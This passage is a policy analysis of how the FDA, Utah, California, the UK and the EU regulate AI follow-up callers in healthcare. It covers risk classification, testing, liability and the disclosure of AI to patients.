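The FDA has cleared at least one product that divides work similarly to the planned Moorfields trial. UpDoc is an app for people with type 2 diabetes who use insulin. Patients can talk to it, but a fixed algorithm sets the dose under a plan their doctor has defined, according to the law firm Steptoe. The FDA's decision summary places UpDoc in class II, the middle of three risk classes.

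The clearance also covers a plan for future changes. According to the FDA's letter, UpDoc's maker doesn't have to notify the agency again about changes that fit the plan, but a major change in intended use needs a new notification. Hospitals could similarly list in a contract which updates an AI caller's maker may install without asking.

In August 2026, FDA asked for views on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, changes no rules. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA's paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices, and that formal policy could be months or years away.

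### The FDA's two axes

The paper proposes rating each function of a device on how independently it acts and on how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence. An AI caller could have any of them, depending on how the hospital uses it.

| Position on the FDA's first scale | What an AI caller might do there |
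|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | Send the patient's answers to the care team |
| Gives information that directs action | Tell the patient to go to an emergency department |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Propose "no concerns", which a clinician confirms |
| Acts with full autonomy | Close the call, with nobody checking |

The last row is debatable because the FDA's examples of autonomous action involve doing something, such as prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection, while closing a call leaves the patient's care unchanged. But if the patient has a detached retina, closing the call can do as much harm as a wrong prescription.

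Functions that only give information can rank differently on the second scale. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives two of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to an emergency department carries a lot. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive. The FDA may also rate functions for patients as riskier, because patients often can't tell when an answer is wrong.

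The proposed tests would suit AI callers fairly well. They include checks of how quickly a device escalates as a conversation develops, whether it reassures too readily, and how it performs for people with different accents. The FDA would count both missed emergencies and needless escalations as failures. It would also test the finished product rather than the language model alone, so a hospital would learn more from the results than from the model's exam scores.

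The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of the device on one group of patients and can cost enough to bankrupt a company. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has made similar suggestions before but has been reluctant to act on them.

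For an AI caller, the exchange would be bad unless the monitoring included patients the caller had cleared. The FDA lists three monitoring methods: repeating the original tests, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for a decline in performance. None necessarily shows what happened to a patient after a calm, plausible call.

### Who answers for an error

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the commenters disagreed widely. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their devices. Their main reason is that the companies are best placed to evaluate the devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

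The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, AI developers, and health systems, puts more weight on safeguards around the device. It asks the FDA not to treat a function as riskier simply because patients use it, and to consider whether a qualified person reviews the output before it affects care. Taking this review into account is reasonable if the reviewer has the time and information to disagree. But it also gives companies a reason to include a clinician who gets two minutes to sign each report, never hears the recording, and can be blamed if the patient is harmed.

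Utah leaves more than one party responsible. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service and preserves patients' other legal remedies. Companies in the pilots must also insure themselves against AI errors or set aside their own funds, and every prescription is issued under a named physician's licence. By Nolla's third stage, that physician may never have looked at nine in ten of the prescriptions issued under their licence.

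Under a separate Utah law, health providers who break the state's AI Act can't escape liability by blaming the AI or its manufacturer, according to the National Law Review. This applies to breaches of that Act, not to every medical error.

For follow-up calls, responsibility should depend on who could have prevented the miss. The maker writes and tests the questions, so it should answer for a badly worded one. The hospital should answer for a flag that nobody read over a weekend, or for using the caller on patients no study had covered. A clinician who cancels a correct flag without ringing the patient has made a clinical decision, and should answer for it like any other. But a clinician who receives only flagged calls can't fairly be held responsible for the patients the software cleared, so the contract should name who is.

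### Britain and the European Union

Sevgi and colleagues report that Dora is a class I medical device in Britain, which is the lowest risk class. The manufacturer of an ordinary class I device declares that it meets the requirements, and no outside body has to assess the device before sale. Dora's classification is therefore not evidence that a regulator has checked how often it misses a detached retina.

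The NHS has its own clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the hospital using it. Each must appoint a clinician as its safety officer, keep a log of hazards and explain in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable. The log might include "patient reports floaters, software records none", with a recording of the answer as the safeguard. The standards don't set a maximum miss rate or a level of supervision, so each hospital has to justify its own.

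The European Union is stricter about classification. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, which means an outside body must assess it. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. A caller like Dora would probably fall under this rule, so hospitals in the EU, unlike those in England, could expect an outside assessment. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds requirements for human oversight of AI in devices that need such an assessment.

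### Telling patients that they are speaking to an AI

The AI Act also requires companies to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. It may not be obvious on the phone. When Sevgi and colleagues played a recorded Dora call to their Turkish-speaking focus group, they asked for reactions to the voice before revealing that the caller was an AI.

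American rules vary by state. Utah's original 2024 law required regulated professionals, such as doctors, to disclose their use of generative AI prominently and in advance, but did not require the patient's consent, according to McDermott's *How the Utah AI Policy Act Impacts Health Professionals*. A 2025 law extended the disclosure requirement to consumer transactions.

Under California's AB 3030, a health facility that uses generative AI to give patients clinical information by phone must give a spoken disclaimer at the start and end of the conversation and tell the patient how to reach a person. The law exempts messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed, but the exemption could rarely cover a generative caller, because nobody can read its sentences in advance.

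Both American laws concern generative AI, so they might not cover a scripted caller like the current English Dora, but patients would have the same reasons to want to know they are talking to a machine. For either kind of caller, a hospital can tell patients this, and how to ask for a nurse, in the appointment text and again in the caller's first sentence.
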